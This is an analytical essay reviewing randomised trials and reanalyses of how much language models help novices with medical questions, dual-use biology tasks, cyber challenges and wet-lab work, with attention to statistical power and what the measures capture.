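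The advice that people ignored was often mixed with worse advice. In the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), the researchers say users struggled to tell good recommendations from bad ones. A model that lists three conditions gets full credit if one is correct, but the user still has to choose among them. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, some participants ignored correct diagnoses.

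It is hard to say how much of the failure was the users' fault. The Star reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to result from user error. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* says the team studied around 30 conversations in detail, so if the estimate comes from those, it rests on about 15 of them.

The scenarios were also invented, and someone with a real pain may describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The researchers did the study in late 2024, using models that were state of the art at the time. OpenAI told reporters that its current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version, which should help with the details people leave out. Follow-up questions may help less when people get the right answer and don't use it. More medical knowledge would hardly help anyone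 name the condition, since the models already named it 94.9% of the time.

Tests without real users didn't predict these failures. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on multiple-choice medical questions than their users did on the scenarios, and model scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to user scores below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had simulated users talk to the models, but the results didn't predict the failures either.

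### Biology questions, with hours to answer them

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues, found a large benefit where the Oxford trial found none. In the study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with limits of 90 minutes for many of the questions and 13 hours for the longest task. Ten people without science backgrounds, including graduates in English and film, did the written questions and alternated between having access to several models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without models.

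Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 4.16 is 2.63 to 6.87, which is easier to picture as accuracy. If *p*₀ is the success rate without a model and *OR* is the odds ratio, the success rate with a model is

*p*₁ = *OR* × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + *OR* × *p*₀)

With *p*₀ at 5%, the interval runs from about 12% to 27%.

The average hides large differences between the sets. The table gives the main scores that Zhang and colleagues report in their text.

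| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Practical work with pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular biology techniques | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (general research skills) | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |
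| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four question sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of that lead may come from the extra time.

On most question sets, at least one model working alone did better than the novices who were using models. The gap is wide on molecular biology techniques, where pasting each question into one of the better models and copying the answer might have nearly doubled the novices' score. The questions were already written out, so the novices' lower scores can't be due to describing a problem badly. They may have asked poor follow-up questions, chosen weaker models, or changed answers that were right.

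Some evidence supports the last of these. About 83% of the participants with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models did better, which fits the Oxford trial, where people passed over correct diagnoses. This is a correlation, though, and deferring helps only while the model is right more often than the user. The users judged this poorly, scoring about 45% when they said they were 100% confident.

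Humanity's Last Exam is the exception, where the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. I would not put much weight on this result, because the set had only 18 questions and the researchers stopped collecting answers early after a few participants found questions from it posted in full online.

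In the long virology task, everyone received the key research paper, and novices with models did no better than those without. The researchers think the paper had already given people much of what a model would have helped them find. If so, part of a model's uplift on the other tasks may come from finding the right source, and an evaluator who gives both groups good reading material will measure less uplift.

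Participants submitted their best guess every half hour. On most sets, scores kept rising for people with models and stayed about the same for people without them, so a study that stopped after 30 minutes would have missed some of the benefit.

Only ten people answered the written questions, a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. Some participants had tested models or written prompts before, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting useful answers from a model. Participants were mostly paid by the hour, with no bonus for a right answer, and people who badly wanted to succeed might have tried harder.

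### An odds ratio without its success rates

The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol in virology, a task closer to writing instructions. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

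The Institute published the odds ratio but not the two success rates, so it is unclear how many more people succeeded. The same formula gives the possible differences between the rates.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with a model | Range from the interval | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3–7% | 4 |
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% | 24 |
| 30% | 67% | 55–77% | 37 |
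| 60% | 88% | 81–92% | 28 |

Four extra people in a hundred would be a very different finding from 37, and both fit an odds ratio of 4.7.

We also learn less about the user from this result than from the Oxford trial. Some models can write feasible protocols by themselves, so a participant may only have needed to ask for one and hand it in, whether or not they understood it. Without the models' own scores on the same task, we can't tell whether participants improved the models' protocols or made them worse.

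### Finishing a whole chain

Many real tasks succeed only if every stage does, whereas a person answering a set of questions can get credit for one good answer. The Institute commissioned RAND to study such tasks in cyber security. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on a randomised trial with 157 people of different skill levels, half of whom could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked through three simulated attacks, each a series of challenges that they had to complete from beginning to end.

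Models made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without one. On the easiest, the completion rate with a model was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 40 novices in each group, and the margin of error on the 18 points would be roughly 20 points either way. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a fairly large benefit to novices.

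The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills or the motivation to carry on. An early gain does little for the final result if the later stages stay hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chain has five stages and a novice has a 60% chance of passing each, so 7.8% finish. Raising the first stage to 90% increases the completion rate to 11.7%. An evaluator who tested only that stage would see a rise of 30 points, although the completion rate had risen by only about four. Spreading the same 30 points evenly, for a 66% chance at each stage, would increase the completion rate to 12.5%.

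Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with models had at least one query refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. By contrast, about 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote nothing that suggested difficulty with safeguards. That figure could overstate how many had no difficulty, since someone may get past a refusal without mentioning it. The two studies also used different tasks.

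The cyber result is already dated in one respect, because a novice's ability to follow a model's instructions matters much less when the model can do the whole job itself on a computer. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported in December that two models had completed a test that simulates a company's computer network.

### What the user brings

These studies differ on who gains most. The cyber trial offers tentative evidence that novices do. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of learning, found no obvious extra benefit for people who began with very little knowledge of the subject, while people who knew somewhat more seemed better able to use the model. The paper suggests that users need some knowledge of the subject to know what to ask and to recognise an incomplete answer.

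The two findings may be compatible. Someone who only has to complete a task can copy an answer they don't understand, but copying teaches them little. Copying would therefore favour novices in a test of completion and hold them back in a test of learning. Following a procedure in a workshop falls between the two, because the novice can copy the words but has to understand them well enough to act on them.

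Most of the evidence suggests that a model's score alone is a poor guide to what its users achieve. Users did far worse than the models in the medical trial and somewhat worse on many of the biology tasks. The gap is partly due to skill and habit, so it could shrink as people get used to models or as the models' questions improve. Evaluators should therefore train participants to use the model and give them plenty of time if they want to know what a determined novice could do, but not if they want to know what happens when ordinary people open a chatbot.

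### Why a good plan on screen is not a finished job

In all of these experiments except the cyber trial, participants finished by choosing or writing an answer, so a model's output could serve as the finished work. Someone who asked a chatbot for a candied-nut recipe could submit it and get full marks if it was correct, without having to make the nuts or know whether the lid should be on.

Scale Labs, which ran the biology study with several partners, says that participants would still have to turn their knowledge into action in the real world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives reason to doubt that this is easy. In its laboratory trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet.

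On-screen studies also remove some of the feedback that a physical task provides. A participant reading about a stomach ache can't press on the sore place and report what happens. Someone at a bench can see that a liquid has turned cloudy, photograph it and ask the model again, but someone who is only writing a plan has no such result to observe. On-screen studies can therefore underestimate what a novice would eventually manage, as well as overestimate it.

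In terms of the earlier formula, an on-screen score is an estimate of *q* × *c* × *u*, the chance that the novice asks well, gets a correct answer and understands it. Where people can copy the answer, the score may not include *u*. The chance of doing the step right the first time also depends on *a*, the chance of performing it properly, which these studies don't measure. Suppose 35% of novices end up with a correct plan that they understand. If the task is one that nine in ten people can perform without practice, such as sticking down a pad, 32% of novices will succeed the first time. If only two in ten can perform it without practice, 7% will succeed.

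## Randomised trials of novices in working laboratories

Besides the difficulties faced by people answering questions on screen, novices in a laboratory must carry out the steps and find out whether the steps worked. Two research teams have published randomised trials of novices in laboratories, one with 153 people and one with ten. The British government has published a finding from its laboratory studies that seems to conflict with the larger trial on whether people do better the more they use a model.

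### Goals without a protocol

The larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

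The researchers told participants what to produce and how good it had to be. They supplied no protocol or equipment training, and participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions, and participants could repeat a task as often as they liked.

Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The internet-only group could watch videos and read forums but couldn't post questions or use a chatbot. Everyone took a four-hour course on using models before learning their group, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

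This design tests more than whether people can follow a given text. Participants had to find or request their own instructions, recognise a usable answer and pick out the right items before starting the physical work. But they didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy supplies, so the results don't show how many novices could manage a whole project alone.

### Nine people who finished

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), a gap small enough that two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

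The rate with a model is 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with a model could plausibly lie between 1.6% and 17%.

The researchers had planned for far more successes. The table compares the success rates they assumed from pilot simulations with the actual rates, some of which come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

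| Task | Assumed, internet alone | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet alone | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes (warm-up) | – | – | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | – | – | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

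A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. This trial had enough people for 90% power to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. But so few people finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, it had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which means a rise to about 17%.

If the models had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would have failed to detect the effect about two times in three. With five successes in the control group, the model group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result. The trial is good evidence against the large effect the researchers designed it to detect, but it provides little evidence about whether models help somewhat, have no effect or hinder novices.

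### The task that models were supposed to help with least

The planning figures put the model group 5 points ahead in cell culture and 27 points ahead in cloning. In the trial, the model group did about 13 points better in cell culture and slightly worse in cloning.

More than half of the people who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, even though it depends on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. In cloning, people with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate, because the models often got the specifics wrong. This happened even though cloning begins with choices that a person can make at a computer, where a model seems more likely to help. The limiting factor for this part of the task was *c* in the earlier formula, the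 chance that the answer is correct.

The cell culture result is the trial's best evidence that models helped, but it is still fairly weak. The difference just missed statistical significance on a one-sided test for a benefit (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and significant (P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests would produce at least one significant result 19% of the time.

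People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. This is consistent with a real benefit, but it adds less evidence than a second experiment would because it comes from the same people.

### Ahead at 21 of 22 steps

A person who gets nine-tenths of the way through a task counts as a failure, just like someone who never starts. The researchers therefore divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, with the same exception.)

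This result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 22 steps are not independent. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a group that starts ahead will tend to stay ahead. Leading on 21 of 22 independent steps would be overwhelming evidence, but this result is closer to leading in four comparisons, all involving the same people.

After seeing the results, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that combines all the tasks and accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that having a language model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that 28% would complete it with a language model, with an interval from 15% to 52%. The researchers put the probability that language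 models help at all at about 86%.

Even the top of that interval is below the gain in Zhang and colleagues' on-screen biology study, where models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (an odds ratio of 4.16). The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that models helped less in the laboratory than on screen.

A modest benefit is quite compatible with a slightly worse main result. The published percentages imply the following numbers of people.

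| | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cloning | 14 | 12 |
| Produced virus | 9 | 14 |
| Did both | 5 | 4 |

Nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture, so the people who did both completed all three core tasks. The model group was five people ahead on one task and two behind on another. Whether it came out ahead overall depended on how much two small groups happened to overlap. Even if models really do multiply the completion rate by 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.3%, the model group would still finish behind about one time in five in a trial of this size.

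It is less clear whether the better progress would have led to more completed tasks. People with models were more likely to start tasks, which required them to choose an approach and work out what they needed. Some of them may have run out of time, in which case a longer trial would have shown more uplift. Or the models may have helped people get sooner to a barrier that stopped both groups. Cloning looks more like the second case, since the model group led at every step until the last and then fell behind.

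### YouTube, photographs and falling confidence

Participants with access to models used them more than any one website, averaging 23 prompts a day. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource in the exit survey, ahead of any single model.

The ranking may overstate YouTube's usefulness, because people who valued AI help could divide their praise among three companies' models. It still agrees with the earlier experiments on video and physical skills. A novice can read that cells look healthy, but a video shows what healthy cells look like and how an experienced person holds the dish. Since both groups had YouTube, the trial can't show how much it helped. But people using the models already had a very good alternative, so the models might have helped more if there had been no videos to watch.

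Participants could also photograph their work and ask a model about it, but 40% of those with models apparently never uploaded an image. The true share could be lower, because the researchers couldn't count images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. People who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52).

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less confident that the models were helping them, while those without became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so general discouragement doesn't explain the difference. One explanation is that an answer can look helpful until someone tries to act on it, and the control arm had no answers to try. Another is that the later weeks had more of the harder tasks, which the models may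 have been worse at.

### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had the internet alone. Each person could attempt the procedure twice.

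| | Internet alone | With ChatGPT o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, chance would still give the group using it a first-attempt lead at least this large about one time in four. The researchers describe the results as consistent with uplift and make no stronger claim. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, for example with writing another prompt. This help probably raised success in both groups, and it makes the rates hard to compare with Active Site's.

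The individual results reveal problems that are not visible in the totals. Most people eventually finished, but participants failed a day's work nine times across both attempts, and eight of those failures came on the second day. One person in each group also completed all three days but had no detectable product. They had apparently met every check along the way, so their success cues were not enough to reveal the failure.

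The invented equipment details mentioned earlier also come from the pilot. While designing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button on machines that had none, which the volunteers found very confusing.

Volunteers also found the talking version distracting and had trouble pointing the camera at their work, and most ended up relying on its text. This suggests that cameras and speech may not solve novices' problems, although the interface was less polished than those the public uses.

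Switching to o1 seemed to fix the red-button problem, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. Judging models tend to favour longer procedures, so training a model to score well with these judges could make it worse for someone working at a bench.

### Does using the model more help?

The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants or the effect size alongside this finding, or a success rate for people without a model. In the Active Site trial, use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens per person, but heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers made the comparison.

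The two findings may be compatible. Active Site estimated an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use, in the same direction as the Institute's result. The interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are consistent with either a strong positive relationship or none.

The two teams may also have counted different things. Active Site averaged each person's tokens per session over all their tasks, so someone could have a high average because of cloning questions unrelated to cell culture. One request for a full protocol can also use more tokens than ten short questions asked during a step. The Institute refers to interaction "during the experiment", which seems closer to the short questions. Those are more likely to help a novice catch an error while it can still be repaired.

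A more basic problem is that participants chose how much to use the models, so how far they got could affect how many questions they asked. Someone building the 50-step wardrobe with a chatbot might reach step 45 after asking about most of the steps along the way, which would make heavy use look helpful. Someone else might still be stuck on step 3 after asking about it 40 times, which would make heavy use look useless. A study with more people of the first kind would find what the Institute found, even if the extra questions didn't help.

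Wrong advice is a less convincing explanation. Bad answers should make extra questions less helpful, but Active Site made its comparison on cell culture, where the models seem to have helped most.

How skilfully participants use a model could matter more than how much they use it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, and that many people may be slow to learn to use it well. If so, the trial could underestimate what practised users would achieve. Counting tokens would not reveal this skill, since twenty vague questions use more tokens than one good one. However, participants who had used language models more before the trial did not clearly gain more from them, which is some evidence against this explanation.

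Active Site's result deserves more weight than the Institute's for now, because only Active Site's numbers are public. But it is weak evidence that using the model more doesn't help. A proper test would encourage some randomly chosen participants to consult the model at every step.

### What forecasters expected

The trial's results surprised most of the people who tried to predict them. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people how many novices would complete the three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The table gives the median forecasts, and the last column divides the second by the first.

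| | Internet alone | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated the novices the most. Their forecast for novices with only the internet was more than four times the actual result. Research on experts' blind spots would predict this, though with only 17 virologists the gap between them and the others could be due to chance. They were more accurate about the relative benefit of models, expecting them to raise success by about a third, very close to the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks (a ratio of 1.32). They may have judged the models' usefulness quite well but forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, or they may have been lucky.

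The forecasters also thought the results mattered for public safety. Before they learned the results, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, was 0.3%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a later trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

Newer models could well do better than those of mid-2025. The trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and according to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the trial's transcripts and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. In November 2026, they still described laboratory trials with such models as future work.

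After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. In a trial of the same size, 11% would be eight or nine people. If the control arm again had five successes, the model arm would need about 13 for a statistically significant difference, so the trial would again fail to show one.

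## What transcripts and notebooks show about why novices failed

A success rate doesn't show why people failed. Suppose two people fail to fix a dripping tap with a chatbot's help. One fitted a washer of the wrong size because the chatbot recommended it. The other fitted the right washer, then damaged the thread while putting the tap back together. A trial would count both as failures. Researchers could tell from the chat logs and a note of what each person fitted that a better model might have saved the first repair but probably not the second.

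In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models did no better overall than novices with the internet alone. Participants kept notebooks, and the researchers saved their searches and their conversations with the models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a reanalysis of how the model group did in the cloning task, using these records to reconstruct what people had done and when.

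### What people asked for and what they used

Before starting any bench work for cloning, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and choose a way to join them. Anyone who got this wrong would fail, however carefully they worked afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues studied this decision partly because they expected models to get it right if people supplied enough information.

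According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with models asked for materials, and 56 of those asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of these 56 completed the task, so 44 people had the right materials and still failed. These figures make a lack of laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. By that standard, someone who asked for every piece would count as having chosen correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

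| | Original coding | Coding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People in the model group | 77 | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success after a right choice | 12 / 56 = 21% | 12 / 29 = 41% |

The original figure was correct, since *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* labels that step "Requested the correct materials", and 56 people had done so. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. This figure supports a claim about how many people requested the correct materials, but readers could easily take it as a count of people who knew what to use.

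### From hands to advice

The recoding changes where people failed, not how many succeeded. Among the 60 who asked for materials, the success rate is the chance of choosing well multiplied by the chance of completing the bench work after a good choice:

- Original coding: 56/60 × 12/56 = 93% × 21% = 20%
- Coding from notebooks: 29/60 × 12/29 = 48% × 41% = 20%

Forty-eight people asked for materials and didn't succeed. In the original coding, 4 of them made the wrong choice and 44 failed later. In the notebooks, 31 made the wrong choice and 17 failed later, which raises the share of failures that began with a wrong choice from 8% to 65%.

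Another measure from the trial also suggests that people were better at the bench work than the success rate implies. The task required two finished pieces of DNA, and 22 people in the model group made at least one of them correctly or nearly so, although only 12 completed the task.

If all 60 had chosen well and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed cloning instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group, and the difference would have been statistically significant on the trial's own test. Wrong choices alone could therefore explain why the trial found no benefit from models in this task.

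A notebook shows which pieces someone used but may not show why. The model may have recommended the wrong pieces, but the person may also have left out information it needed, misread a correct answer or overruled one, as some people in the Oxford medical trial did. The transcripts support the first explanation, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Still, some of the 31 people who chose wrongly may have had good advice.

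The mix of causes may also differ by task. In cell culture, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions, and more than two-thirds of the model group succeeded. Failures there are less likely to come from a wrong initial choice.

### Why 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say only that success at the hands-on step "could be as high as 41%", because nobody knows how the people who chose the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. Those who chose well may have been more skilled or more careful, which would also have helped them with the hands-on step.

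An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30 of the 60 people are careful, and 24 of them choose the right materials, of whom 11 succeed. Of the other 30, 5 choose the right materials and 1 of those succeeds. These numbers match the real totals of 29 right choices and 12 successes. If everyone had been given the right materials and each group had succeeded at the same rate, about 14 of the careful people and 6 of the others would have succeeded, which is 33% of the 60.

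The trial offers some evidence that reasoning ability mattered. Participants took a non-verbal reasoning test that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. Each additional standard deviation in score was associated with 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94). Earlier biology experience made no measurable difference, although nobody had much. Too few people succeeded at cloning for the researchers to run the same analysis, but reasoning seems at least as likely to help with working out which pieces of DNA fit together as with keeping cells alive.

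Classifying people by their last attempt could also push the figure up. A novice who can't tell a bad choice from a clumsy movement could easily choose the right materials, make a mistake at the bench, blame the materials and switch to the wrong ones. The notebook coding would count this as a wrong choice, although the first error was in technique. If eight of the 31 people had done this, the success rate after a right choice would be 12 out of 37, or 32%.

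Other problems would make 41% too low. People who found the right materials only in the last week had little time to practise using them. The models may also have given bad advice about the bench work, in which case some of the 17 later failures weren't due to poor skill either. With only 29 people, chance alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

The main finding holds under all of these possibilities. Even a rate of 32% is well above 21%, and the original coding clearly overstated how many people failed only because of poor manual technique.

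### Newer models and poor prompts

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 avoid several of the 2025 models' mistakes and cope much better with low-quality prompts. The second improvement may matter more for novices, because people who know little about a task are the least able to give the model the information it needs. The participant who asked about stomach pains without saying where the pains were or when they came had this problem.

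Consistent with the first finding, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many standard test questions no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones.

It is less clear whether better prompts would have helped much. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had seven models operate specialised software, giving them increasingly detailed prompts to imitate users with more knowledge. Extra detail improved some results but not others, and the researchers think even an expert might struggle to predict which details would help. Operating software differs from advising a beginner, but the result is a reason to doubt that a lesson in writing fuller prompts would have enabled most of the 31 to succeed.

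These comparisons used text, and no new group of novices has used the 2026 models in a laboratory. A better first answer would also change the rest of the conversation, leading to different follow-up questions and new chances for misunderstanding. Novices who got past the first decision because of better advice would then have to do the bench work, and in the invented example above, about three-quarters of them would still fail.

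### Is practice the main barrier?

The reanalysis bears on a long-running dispute about tacit knowledge. Some people think a lack of practice, more than a lack of information, keeps novices from doing dangerous laboratory work. If they are right, a model that only supplies words can't help novices much.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* bases its case for practice on the risk of contamination. Bacteria multiply, so a small lapse that lets in a single one can ruin a culture within hours. An experienced person may catch a faint smell before anything looks wrong. A model's instructions can include a warning about bad smells, but a novice who has never smelled a healthy culture has nothing to compare them with, so inexperience makes errors harder to notice as well as more likely.

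The trial provides some of the best evidence for this view. The warm-up task was only to measure tiny volumes of coloured liquid accurately, yet so few people passed at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the requirement for moving on to other tasks. People needed a median of five attempts to pass with models and eight without. In the cloning task, 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. Active Site thinks inexperience, the difficulty of the tasks and the short time probably all contributed to the low success rates in both groups. The stadium tourniquet trial suggests something similar, since people with a printed card did far worse than those who had an hour of practice.

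In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio replied that inexperience is weak protection. They objected to treating unwritten skills as a single large barrier, because the time needed to learn them ranges from days to years.

| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Hand techniques, such as measuring small volumes | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
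| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only the skills near the top of this list. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical science degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

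These numbers show that many people can learn, but they don't show how easy it is to learn without a teacher. Most degree students and competitors have teachers, and the figures leave out everyone who tried alone and gave up.

The trial is better evidence for SecureBio's side than the examples that side gives. With nobody teaching them, half of the control arm had passed the warm-up after about three days, and half of the model group after about two. In cell culture, which depends heavily on sterile technique, half of the control arm had succeeded after about 45 days, and half of the model group after about 31. Participants were also working on other tasks, so these aren't pure learning times, but they agree quite well with the estimate of weeks without supervision.

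However, participants worked in favourable conditions, spending four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. They also averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, where the general average is 100, so novices from the whole population might well be slower.

Both sides can therefore cite the same results. Most novices fail at first, as the case for practice predicts, but many don't remain novices for long. The protection inexperience offers depends largely on how many attempts a person can make and whether they can tell when one has failed. In the warm-up, people could try again as often as they liked, and an accurate test decided whether they had passed. A baker gets similar feedback by cutting open a loaf. If failures stay hidden or each attempt uses up scarce materials, people learn much less from practice.

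The cloning results weaken one version of the argument for practice. The decision that stopped 31 people depended on information that a specialist could have written down and a better model could have given, not on touch or smell. An evaluator who attributes every laboratory failure to tacit knowledge may conclude that a model is harmless when it has only made mistakes that its successor will not make.

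*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further than SecureBio and concludes from a set of examples that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But examples of good guidance don't show that someone could carry it out. In Active Site's trial, which used harmless tasks, most people with access to models failed to complete cloning, some of them even after choosing correctly.

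An experiment could measure how much know-how can be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) randomly assigned novice tutors to different written versions of experts' tacit knowledge, some of them produced with a language model. Each tutor then replied to five conversations that ended in a student's mistake, and the study assessed how useful and caring the replies were. Replying to a student takes only words, so this can't test muscle memory. But the same design would work for kneading bread, with some beginners getting a model's description of how the dough should feel and others getting an hour with a baker. If the description helped almost as much as the hour with a baker, practice would matter less than its defenders think.

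### What the records leave out

Notebooks record some errors much better than others. People who choose the wrong piece of DNA will write down its name. People who pick up the wrong tube by accident will probably write down the name of the one they meant to use, and those who forget a step may not mention it at all. An analyst who works from notebooks may therefore overestimate the share of errors that were mistakes rather than slips or lapses. Some of the 29 people who appear to have chosen and used the right materials may not have used them.

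Even a complete notebook needs interpretation. Rodriguez and colleagues did their coding after the trial, when they already knew how many people had succeeded, and they had to choose a rule for classifying people, such as going by their last attempt. In *How2Everything*, people judging short everyday procedures agreed much less about where the first failure occurred than about whether there was one. Finding the decisive error in eight weeks of someone else's notes is unlikely to be easier.

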